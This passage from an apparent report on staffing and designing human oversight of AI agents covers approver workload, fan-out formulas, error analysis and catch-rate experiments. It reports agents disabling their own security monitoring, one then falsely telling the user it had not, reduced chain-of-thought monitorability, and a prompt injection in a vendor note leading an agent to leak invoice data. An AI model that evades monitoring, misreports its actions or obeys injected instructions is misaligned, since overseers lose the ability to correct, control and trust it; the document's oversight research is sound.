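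*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the agents' writing speed with adult reading speed in tokens per second. Adults read 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second at the usual approximation of 0.75 English words to a token. The agents therefore wrote six to nine times as fast as an adult reads.

The comparison is rough. Agents pause while their tools run, so they don't write continuously at that speed. The token counts in *TraceLab* also include reasoning text that the agents' logs store encrypted, which users can't read. But the reading rate is for ordinary prose, and checking a script may take longer.

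Even so, an approver working alone can read only about 24 words in a six-second decision. The median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded produced 214 tokens, which would take 40 seconds to read. Reviewing a finished session can also require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to produce a one-line answer, and reading those messages would take about half an hour.

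The display for "exports_old" would already take longer than six seconds to read. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable transparency", showing the few cues that let a person recognise a failure while they can still act on it. Here, the cue might be a single line: "Payroll report reads this folder every Friday. No backup." But something has to select that line from everything else, and a cue the designers didn't foresee will not appear. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who concluded, after an OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, that people cannot realistically monitor so much activity without more AI.

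### When the assistant writes the account

An assistant can reduce how much the overseer has to read by explaining what it is doing. But the assistant writes the plan, the description of each command, the progress notes and the final summary, so much of the evidence about its work comes from the same process that may have gone wrong. Ordinary equipment has no equivalent to these explanations. An altimeter, for example, measures air pressure, and its reading doesn't depend on whether the engine is running properly.

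A description of a command often contains the judgement that the approver has to check. For example, "Remove outdated export files" assumes that the files are outdated. If the assistant has misread the situation, it will probably describe it wrongly too, without any intent to deceive. The approver then sees a command and a description that agree, which looks like confirmation that the command is right.

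Many models also generate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Developers monitor this text because it can reveal a harmful intention before any damage occurs. A company that buys an assistant may not be able to see it, as the encrypted logs in *TraceLab* illustrate. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models. OpenAI told Axios that the model writes out its reasoning less often and that this was unintentional.

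OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is evidence that an overseer would have less to catch. But the count includes only behaviour that the monitoring detected, and the overseer still has to recognise the cases that remain.

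A person can also ask the assistant to explain its actions afterwards. Passi and Singh consider such explanations unstable evidence, often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and a poor substitute for a reliable record. A coherent explanation can make a reviewer feel better informed without helping them find errors.

AI agents can remove the monitoring that overseers rely on, as two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on 3 October turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Earlier in the session, someone had told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent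 moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

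These few cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show why awareness of limits is so hard to acquire here. Nobody learning to supervise the first agent would have been taught that a remark about Slack could later disable a security alert, and even the company that built the model couldn't fully explain it. In the second case, a user who relied on the agent's answer would have believed the monitor was still running. Comparing the program's files before and after would have shown whether it was.

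### Independent records and better screens

Overseers don't have to rely on what the assistant writes, because the software that carries out each tool call can also record the command, the time and the result. The desk can show this record beside the assistant's description and label each one. Overseers can then treat the assistant's explanation as a claim to check. If it writes that nobody has read a folder since March, they can check the server's access records. The agent must not be able to change the records, though. The security alerts that the first OpenAI agent turned off were also an independent safeguard, and they failed because the agent could change them.

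In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers examined how an agent had worked and found an error that an automatic check of its answer had missed. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin of the expected result and passed the check. With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

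Another task was to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher checked the results by plotting the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something has gone wrong, even if the agent reports success. The check works because flies walk the same way regardless of which model analyses the video. An overseer who cannot form a dependable mental model of the assistant can still form one of the subject it is working on. In an office, for example, the overseer may know that payroll runs on Friday and which folders it needs.

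The plot doesn't reveal when every label is off by a single video frame. An agent can cause this error by confusing programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one. The code runs without errors and the lines still alternate, but each label is attached to the wrong moment. Similarly, an approver who checks that the payroll folder still exists may miss that a command has altered the files inside it. A separate check catches only errors that affect what it measures. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught, so it shows that independent evidence can work but not how often it does.

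A better interface can help people use that evidence, but there is less support for the idea that it makes them better overseers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. In the ninth week, the researchers added several features and used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions.

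Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. One said that sharing gave them a better understanding of the assistant. Ratings of how well they had mastered the task rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. All eight still raised doubts about whether their feedback made any difference, and they had seen it change the assistant only once. The study had eight participants and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can identify problems but not measure effects reliably. It examined the quality of the work and didn't test whether the tutors missed fewer errors. In the trial by Long and colleagues, a dashboard made it easier for 16 developers to notice when agents needed attention, but did not significantly improve their sense of control or their perceived success in redirecting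 the agents.

Approvers at the desk get some of the feedback the tutors lacked, because a rejection stops the command at once. When they allow an action, they depend on other people for feedback. If the payroll report fails on Friday, whoever repairs it should tell the approver who allowed the folder to be removed.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant ought to do, and one noticed that they had treated a behaviour as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. The tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show people where they differ, but that someone with authority has to set it. Evaluators need a standard too, because they cannot count missed errors until they know what an error is. The same question arises at the desk whenever a file is described as "old" in a session. The system owner could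 decide, for instance, that the assistant may propose deleting a folder only if no program has read it for 90 days and someone has successfully restored its backup. The desk software can then check both conditions against the server's records and show the approver the result in fewer than 24 words.

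## How many overseers are needed and how much each can handle

A good display shortens each decision, but the company must still decide how many overseers it needs, which HSI calls a manpower question. Analysts multiply the number of times a task occurs in an hour by the time it takes, which gives the hours of work. They then divide by the share of an hour that one person can be busy without doing the work worse, which gives the number of people needed.

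### The staffing calculation

The maintenance desk receives 600 permission prompts an hour. If an approver needs 20 seconds for each, enough to read about 80 words, the prompts take 12,000 seconds, or 3.33 person-hours, of work every hour. Four approvers could just about keep up, but they would be busy 83 per cent of the time. To keep them busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the desk needs 3.33 ÷ 0.7 = 4.8 approvers, which rounds up to five.

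The ceiling comes from research on people who supervise automated vehicles. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. None of those operators was approving an AI assistant's actions, so 70 per cent is only a starting point for setting the desk's limit.

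Approvers also need some slack because waiting times rise steeply as they get busier. Suppose one approver handles items that arrive at random and take three minutes each. If *u* is the share of time the approver is busy, the average wait before they start on an item is 3 × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*)) minutes, according to queueing theory. The wait is about two minutes when the approver is busy 60 per cent of the time, three and a half minutes at 70 per cent, and more than 13 minutes at 90 per cent. The desk's queue cannot grow for ever, because a session waiting for an answer sends no further prompts. But a longer queue delays employees' repairs, which puts pressure on the approvers to click faster.

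Now suppose the company adds an automatic check that escalates 2 per cent of the actions, so only 12 an hour reach a person. These are the doubtful cases, so assume that each takes three minutes, which gives one approver 36 minutes of work an hour. But the approver has not been following the session that sent the escalation. If they need another three minutes each time to read the request and find out what the session has already done, the work doubles to 72 minutes an hour, and the desk needs two people.

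| What reaches the desk each hour | Time for each | Person-hours of work | After dividing by 0.7 | Approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts | 20 seconds | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 12 escalations | 3 minutes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 12 escalations, with time to regain context | 6 minutes | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2 |

The check removes 98 per cent of the prompts, but the number of approvers falls only from five to two. One person could stay under the ceiling only if each escalation took no more than three and a half minutes, including the time to regain context. A display that puts the request and the session's earlier actions on one screen could shorten escalations enough for the company to need one approver instead of two.

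All these times are assumptions, and the number of approvers needed is sensitive to them. If 5 per cent of the 600 prompts start scripts that take three minutes to read, the average time per prompt rises from 20 seconds to 28 and the desk needs seven approvers instead of five. If every prompt took 40 seconds, the time it takes to read the median agent step in the recordings by Zhu and colleagues, the desk would need ten.

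### Fan-out

Engineers who work on robots and drones usually ask how many machines one operator can run. They call this number fan-out. A machine can work alone for a certain time before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This is its neglect time, NT. The operator then spends some interaction time, IT, bringing it back up. Each machine's cycle lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the operator's time, so the number of machines that fit into one operator's time is:

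FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

When every action needs approval, each session at the desk sends a prompt every two minutes. The approver spends 20 seconds on it and can ignore the session for the other 100 seconds (the neglect time), so the fan-out, or the number of sessions one approver can handle, is 100 ÷ 20 + 1 = 6. With the automatic check, each session escalates 0.6 actions an hour, or one every 100 minutes. If the approver spends three minutes on each escalation, the neglect time is 97 minutes and the fan-out is 97 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 33.

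This is the staffing calculation in reverse, and it gives the same answers. Dividing the 20 sessions by a fan-out of six gives 3.3 approvers. But the formula assumes the operator is busy every minute. Applying the 70 per cent ceiling lowers the limit of 33 sessions to 23, so one person can still cover the desk's 20.

### What waiting does to the estimate

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the basic formula sets the limit too high because machines often have to wait for their operator. People solve complex problems one at a time, so if two drones need help at once, one of them joins a queue. A drone may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting time, WT, to the formula:

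FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Here WT is the sum of waits in the queue and waits caused by lost situation awareness. IT already includes the time the operator takes to understand the problem, decide what to do and send the command.

In an experiment to see how much this mattered, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The experiment compared four levels of automation, with three people at each. At the lowest level, the operator had the schedule as a table. The second level replaced the table with a timeline, and the third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Each person completed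 two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

Including the waiting times from the busier session reduced the predicted number of drones one person could manage by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. The number fell by 36 per cent even at the highest level, which should have left the operator with little to do. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Operators who received recommendations became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

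The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three people at each level. The percentages also describe changes in a prediction. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not find the number of drones at which people could no longer cope.

The three minutes an approver at the desk needs to regain context have the same effect. The fan-out becomes 97 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1, or about 17 sessions instead of 33. Cummings and Mitchell would count this time as part of IT, but the denominator would be the same. One approver can no longer cover 20 sessions. At the 70 per cent ceiling, each can cover 12, so the desk still needs two people.

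Waits caused by lost awareness are harder to include. A session may work from a wrong interpretation of its task for some time without doing anything that the check escalates, so the approver gets no signal to look at it. If approvers noticed such problems ten minutes late on average, the formula would give a fan-out of seven. That figure is probably too low, because an approver who has overlooked one session can still do useful work on another. The fall from 33 to 17 is more reliable, because regaining context does take up the approver's time.

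### Testing the formulas

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked such predictions against what people could do. Twelve participants directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. Larger teams collected more objects, up to about six robots. But participants also left more robots behind with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four, so the best team size was between four and six.

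None of the four methods they tried predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from participants with more robots, because neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect time, while people with eight left each robot alone for longer. The version with waiting times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low.

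If the company tests its desk with two sessions and a keen approver, it will probably measure short neglect times and conclude that each person can handle only a few sessions. It should measure with all 20 sessions running. The formulas also treat the machines as identical and independent, but the desk's sessions do different work and can affect one another. For example, one may be restarting a server while another is copying files from it.

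### How many coding agents developers run

Developers who use coding agents run far fewer than 33 at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 who regularly ran several sessions at the same time, most commonly three. One developer gave small, isolated problems to 20 sessions, as many as the desk has. Another, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". If three is the most a developer can manage, the basic formula implies that each agent can work alone for only twice as long as it then occupies the developer. The desk's longer neglect time depends on an automatic check that answers 98 per cent of the questions.

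Better tools can help one person handle more agents at once. Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, a dashboard and planning tool they built, with 16 developers. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with ordinary tools and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs with ParallelPilot. With ParallelPilot, they completed 63 per cent more jobs per minute and had an average of 3.25 agents running at the busiest moment, compared with 2.31 without it. However, they did not feel significantly more in control.

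The developers did not have to review the code or merge it into a larger project, so the 63 per cent measures how much work they could start and keep track of. It leaves out the slow part of oversight, which is judging whether the work is right. Most of the 16 were also fairly new to running several agents, and the sessions were short. The trial is good evidence for giving approvers a dashboard, but it does not justify giving each of them more sessions.

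### Predicting workload

The staffing calculation counts 20 seconds spent on a familiar command the same as 20 seconds on an obscure script, although the script is much harder work. Workload means the demands of a person's tasks relative to their capacity, and human modelling in an HSI programme is done partly to predict it.

One common method is a task-network model. The analyst charts the operator's tasks, gives each task a range of durations, and sets the probability of each branch. A computer then runs through the chart many times. IMPRINT, a program from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses this method. The analyst also rates how heavily each task draws on sight, hearing, thought and movement, and the program adds up the ratings for tasks that overlap. It then graphs workload over time so the analyst can look for peaks.

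The separate ratings are based on multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed. It holds that people have several partly separate pools of attention, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. A driver on an empty road can follow a conversation but cannot read a letter. An approver who has to read a script and a chat message from the system's owner needs their eyes for both. If the owner phoned instead, the approver could listen while looking at the script, but they would still be handling two streams of language, so the gain would be limited.

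For the desk, the chart could follow the six steps and the branches of the approver's task analysis. The simulation would then show how often several long scripts arrive within the same few minutes, which can't be seen from an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

The analyst can time the human steps from recorded sessions. The branch probabilities depend on the assistant and are much less stable. A new version of the assistant might combine ten small commands into one script, which would cut the number of prompts but make each one harder to judge. The approvers' workload would change even though nobody had altered their job, and the analyst would have to rerun the workload model with new figures.

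### Measuring workload

Once people can try the work, the usual way to measure their workload is to ask them. NASA researchers developed a questionnaire for this in the 1980s, the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Most researchers now skip the original weighting procedure and add up the ratings.

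The desk can use the questionnaire to compare arrangements, for example by having the same approvers work at 60, 120 and 180 prompts an hour, but no total score on it marks the point at which a person has too much to do. If 600 prompts arrive each hour, each member of a team of five handles 120.

Other measures of workload also have drawbacks. Error rates can stay low even while people exhaust themselves to avoid mistakes. Researchers can add a second task, such as pressing a button when a tone sounds, and measure how much more slowly people respond when they are busy, but the second task adds to the workload. Heart rate and pupil size also change with workload, but researchers disagree about which signals are reliable.

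The desk's software could supply some of this information without interrupting anyone. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson used records of pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. Their program predicted whether a pilot's rating on a NASA-TLX workload scale would be high or low, using details such as the time before the pilot first sent a drone a new route. It was right 64 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the scale, compared with about half the time for guessing. The data came from only ten pilots, who had to speak their commands to a researcher because of the pandemic. A manager could use similar predictions at the desk to decide when to ask whether an approver needs a break, but they are not accurate enough to set staffing levels.

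Language models may also make it possible to estimate ratings before recruiting anyone. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot, then fill in the questionnaire. A language model completed the same tasks while playing the part of a person, and predicted the ratings. Its average ratings correlated fairly closely with the human ones, at up to 0.83. This was partly an easy test, because the correlation covered all six scales, and a model can predict that writing an email takes more mental than physical effort.

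Each task also came in two harder versions. One made the task itself more complex, and the other made the information harder to find or use. The people and the model both rated these versions as more work than the original, but in the email and shopping tasks they disagreed about which was harder. In the shopping task, people found the awkward layout more taxing, while the model gave the complex purchase a higher rating. In the email task, people rated the more complex version higher, though the difference was marginal, while the model gave a higher rating to the version with harder-to-use information.

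That is a serious limitation for the desk, where a designer may have to choose between showing approvers more complicated scripts and showing them simpler ones on a cluttered screen. Simulated users could help weed out clearly bad designs before real approvers spend time on them, but Kuo and colleagues do not propose replacing human studies with simulations. Their participants also finished in about half an hour or less, so the study provides little evidence about the seventh hour of a shift.

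### Too much work and too little

Heavy workload reduces situation awareness because tasks compete for attention. Cummings and Mitchell note that light workload can reduce it too, through boredom and complacency. A staffing plan therefore needs a minimum workload as well as a maximum. If the automatic check escalated 0.2 per cent of actions instead of 2 per cent, the desk would receive about one an hour. Even at six minutes each, the approver would be idle for nearly 53 minutes of each hour and would then have to make a difficult decision about an unfamiliar session.

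The company can give an overseer who is waiting for escalations other work, such as auditing finished sessions. Auditing keeps them familiar with what the assistant normally does. The company has to include those hours in its staffing calculation, along with the time it takes to switch between an audit and an urgent escalation.

Security teams already face the opposite problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites industry figures from 2023 in which these teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, close to the desk's 4,800 prompts. The teams could not deal with 67 per cent of the alerts and reported that 83 per cent were false alarms. Analysts who see that many false alarms learn to ignore whole types of alert. This is sensible on most days, but it is disastrous when a real attack triggers an alert they have learned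 to ignore.

Conklin and colleagues also object to treating a reviewer's capacity as constant. Their example is a submarine technician who reviews security alerts while the boat is surfacing or manoeuvring through traffic. They propose estimating the technician's workload from data the boat already records, such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holding back minor alerts when the workload is high. They present the link between these conditions and the quality of review as a hypothesis that still needs testing. For the maintenance desk, this approach would mean planning staffing around days such as a server failure or the end-of-month payroll run. Requests and escalations may both rise on those days, when a wrong deletion would do the most harm, and a desk staffed for the average hour would have no spare staff.

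### When escalating more makes things worse

It seems natural to assume that sending more actions to a person is always safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation in which it is not. An automatic check gave a risk score to each of 125 actions by coding agents. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. The reviewer started out perfect and became less reliable after a certain number of reviews, C. The probability of catching a dangerous action at the *n*th review was:

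r = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

With C set to 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied how many actions the check escalated and counted the dangerous actions that either the check or the tired reviewer let through.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through with everything escalated |
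|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases because the extra reviews used up attention the reviewer needed for the dangerous actions later in the queue. This did more harm than the check's own mistakes.

Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve is also harsh, because the simulated reviewer never recovers. On that curve, one of the desk's five approvers, handling 120 prompts an hour, would reach the lowest level after 33 minutes and stay there all day. Two thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, whereas one in 1,000 at the desk is seriously harmful. The desk therefore has no reason to adopt the 64 per cent setting. To find the right setting, it would need to measure how its approvers' success in catching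 dangerous commands declines, and how many such commands the automatic check lets through.

The model does show that the case for more escalation depends on those two measurements. An extra prompt helps if the action has a reasonable chance of being harmful and the approver still has attention to give it. If nearly all the extra prompts are for harmless actions and each one makes the approver a little less careful, they can do more harm than good. The simulation also keeps the number of reviewers fixed, but a company can hire more or rotate them more often so that each handles fewer prompts before a rest.

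### The US Navy's reduced crews

Every staffing estimate depends on assumed working times, and an organisation that wants to save money has a reason to choose optimistic ones. In 2001 the US Navy began reducing its surface ship crews under an initiative called optimal manning. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) found that ship programmes varied considerably in how far they used the available HSI methods to set crew sizes.

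The Navy calculates a crew's size in much the same way as the desk's. Analysts add up the work on a ship, and a computer model converts it into a number of sailors, using a standard number of weekly working hours per sailor. In 2002 the Navy raised this standard from 67 hours to 70. An imaginary ship with 21,000 hours of work a week would need about 313 sailors at 67 hours and 300 at 70, so the change would cut about 13 posts without reducing the work.

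According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy made this change without the analysis its own guidance called for. It also counted only the work done at sea, on the untested assumption that crews had less to do in port. Between 2001 and 2009, the crews of cruisers and destroyers shrank by about 16 per cent, while the Navy was replacing classroom courses with computer-based training. These savings in the manpower and training domains made each other's effects worse. Leaders on the ships told GAO that new arrivals needed more teaching on board, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to provide it.

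In 2010 the Navy concluded that its crew reductions had harmed ships' readiness and began reversing them. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. GAO did not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of longer deployments and other causes, so the reductions may account for only part of those higher costs.

An internal Navy study in 2014 found that sailors at sea did about 90 hours of productive work a week instead of the planned 70. With training and other duties, they were on duty for 108 hours. *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017) reports that the Navy Secretary, Richard Spencer, dismissed the study as self-reported and unscientific, and thought it had counted meals as work. People may well overstate their hours when asked, but the Navy changed its standards after a full reassessment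 in 2018. The required crew for one class of destroyer then rose by 32 people, or about 10 per cent. GAO noted in 2021 that the Navy had found that overwork and fatigue, along with poor training, contributed to two collisions in 2017.

The maintenance desk could make each of these mistakes. Raising the ceiling on approvers' busy time from 70 to 85 per cent would reduce the number needed from five to four, even though they would handle just as many prompts. If the work took 29 per cent longer than planned, as it did on the ships, each prompt would take about 26 seconds, and five approvers would be busy 86 per cent of the time instead of 67. The desk's equivalent of work in port is the work approvers do away from the prompts, such as checking results, training and talking to system owners.

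Keeping five approvers at their screens for all eight hours also takes 40 staff hours a day. If each employee has an average of six hours a day for prompts after breaks, leave and other duties, the company has to employ seven. A correct figure helps only if the company fills the posts. GAO found in 2024 that the Navy did not fill all the positions its ships required, and that some of the sailors it had assigned were unavailable for duty.

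Crews tend to grow as the Navy gets to know a new type of ship, a GAO director explained in GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017). The company should expect something similar with a new assistant, and can allow for it by starting with more approvers than the calculation requires. The time used for each prompt also matters, because approvers who are short of time will click faster. If a manager times rushed approvers at ten seconds a prompt and uses that figure, the calculation gives three approvers, and the desk becomes busier still. The timings should come from approvers who have enough time to carry out every step and can say afterwards what the command would have done.

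## Estimating how often the overseer will fail

Even approvers with enough time will let some harmful actions through. Before the company decides what the assistant may do, it needs to know roughly what share they will miss, because it can let the assistant do far more if approvers stop nine in ten harmful actions than if they stop one in ten. Human error analysis produces this estimate by listing the errors a person could make at each point in the job, then working out how likely they are.

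### Listing the errors

A common method for making the list is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. It starts from a hierarchical task analysis, such as the approver's six steps. The analyst classifies each step as an action, a check, a search for information, a communication or a choice, and each category has its own set of standard errors. For example, a person can skip a check, leave it unfinished or check the wrong thing. The analyst keeps the errors that could plausibly happen, notes whether anyone would have a chance to correct them, and proposes a remedy.

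| Step | Plausible error | Chance to put it right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the session and its task | Reads the request from another of the 20 sessions | At step 3, if the mismatch is obvious | Show the request inside the prompt |
| 2. Work out what the action will do | Reads the command but not the script it starts | None before the script runs | Display the lines that delete or send data |
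| 3. Compare the action with the request | Relies on the assistant's description | None before the command runs | Show the target the requester named beside the actual target |
| 4. Judge the cost of a mistake | Confirms that a backup exists, but not that it works | None after the deletion | Show the last successful restoration |
| 5. Allow, reject or refer the action | Clicks "allow" out of habit | Only if the action is reversible | Send irreversible actions to the system owner |
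| 6. Check the result | Skips the check because another prompt has arrived | A later audit | Have software compare the system before and after |

SHERPA grades the likelihood of each error only as low, medium or high, based on whether and how often it has happened before, so records of past failures help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In one of those 31, the agent asked to run a routine-looking setup script without showing the code inside it. The desk's analyst should therefore grade approving the script unread as a likely error. We can't tell from these reports how often review works, because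 people report cases where something went wrong.

People also miss faults when they do check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output could be correct, visibly broken or contain hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence against it "automation bias".

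An analyst using SHERPA examines one step at a time, so can overlook harm that builds up over several prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and an ordinary prompt does not show where the file's contents came from. An approver could handle every prompt correctly on the information given and still allow the leak. The analyst has to add such errors to the list separately, by asking what a series of acceptable actions could add up to.

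### From a list to a probability

The next step needs error rates, which the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H) method supplies for nuclear power plants. It starts with a nominal error rate, *N*, of 1 per cent for diagnosis and 0.1 per cent for action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that diagnosis covers all the thinking a task requires, including the decision to act. Action covers carrying out that decision, such as pressing a button. The approver's work is therefore nearly all diagnosis.

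The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is above 1 if the factor makes errors more likely and below 1 if it makes them less likely. Multiplying them together gives a combined adjustment, *M*, and the probability of error is:

P = N × M

Several bad ratings can push this above 1, which is impossible for a probability. In that case the analyst uses:

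P = (N × M) ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

Suppose an analyst rates the desk's ordinary prompt, which shows the command and a one-line description. The analyst rates judging whether the action fits the request as moderately complex (a multiplier of 2) and the interface as poor (a multiplier of 10). The estimate is 0.01 × 2 × 10, so the approver would miss 20 per cent of harmful actions. The fuller display designed for the "exports_old" request might raise the interface rating to nominal and cut the estimate to 2 per cent.

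A second analyst might add fatigue. Whaley and colleagues note that people's performance on long monitoring tasks typically drops after about 30 minutes. Degraded fitness has a multiplier of 5, which raises *M* to 100 and, with the second formula, the miss rate to 50 per cent. Both analysts could defend their ratings. Under the guidance, they should adjust a factor only when they have enough information and it affects performance, but with a new kind of job that is hard to know without watching people do it.

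### What 1,053 testers did

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured the miss rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

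Anthropic also put the same commands through the automatic check used in Claude Code's auto mode. The results were:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6 per cent and the check's was 89 per cent. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate did not change with session length. With five approvers at the desk, each would answer 50 prompts in the first 25 minutes of a shift.

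The experiment is large enough that chance alone could not explain the gap, but its setting differs from the desk in important ways. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing in a deletion, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so we cannot tell from the results whether some people are consistently good at catching them. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also sells the product that the results favour.

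A catch rate also doesn't measure how much sound work a safeguard stops. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. At that rate, the check would block about 19 sound actions a day at the desk. The same test included 52 real actions in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of these, a higher share than the 11 per cent of planted commands it missed. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the check was "arguably a regression".

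Data from real use support the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

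### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

In two independent experiments, people caught much more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

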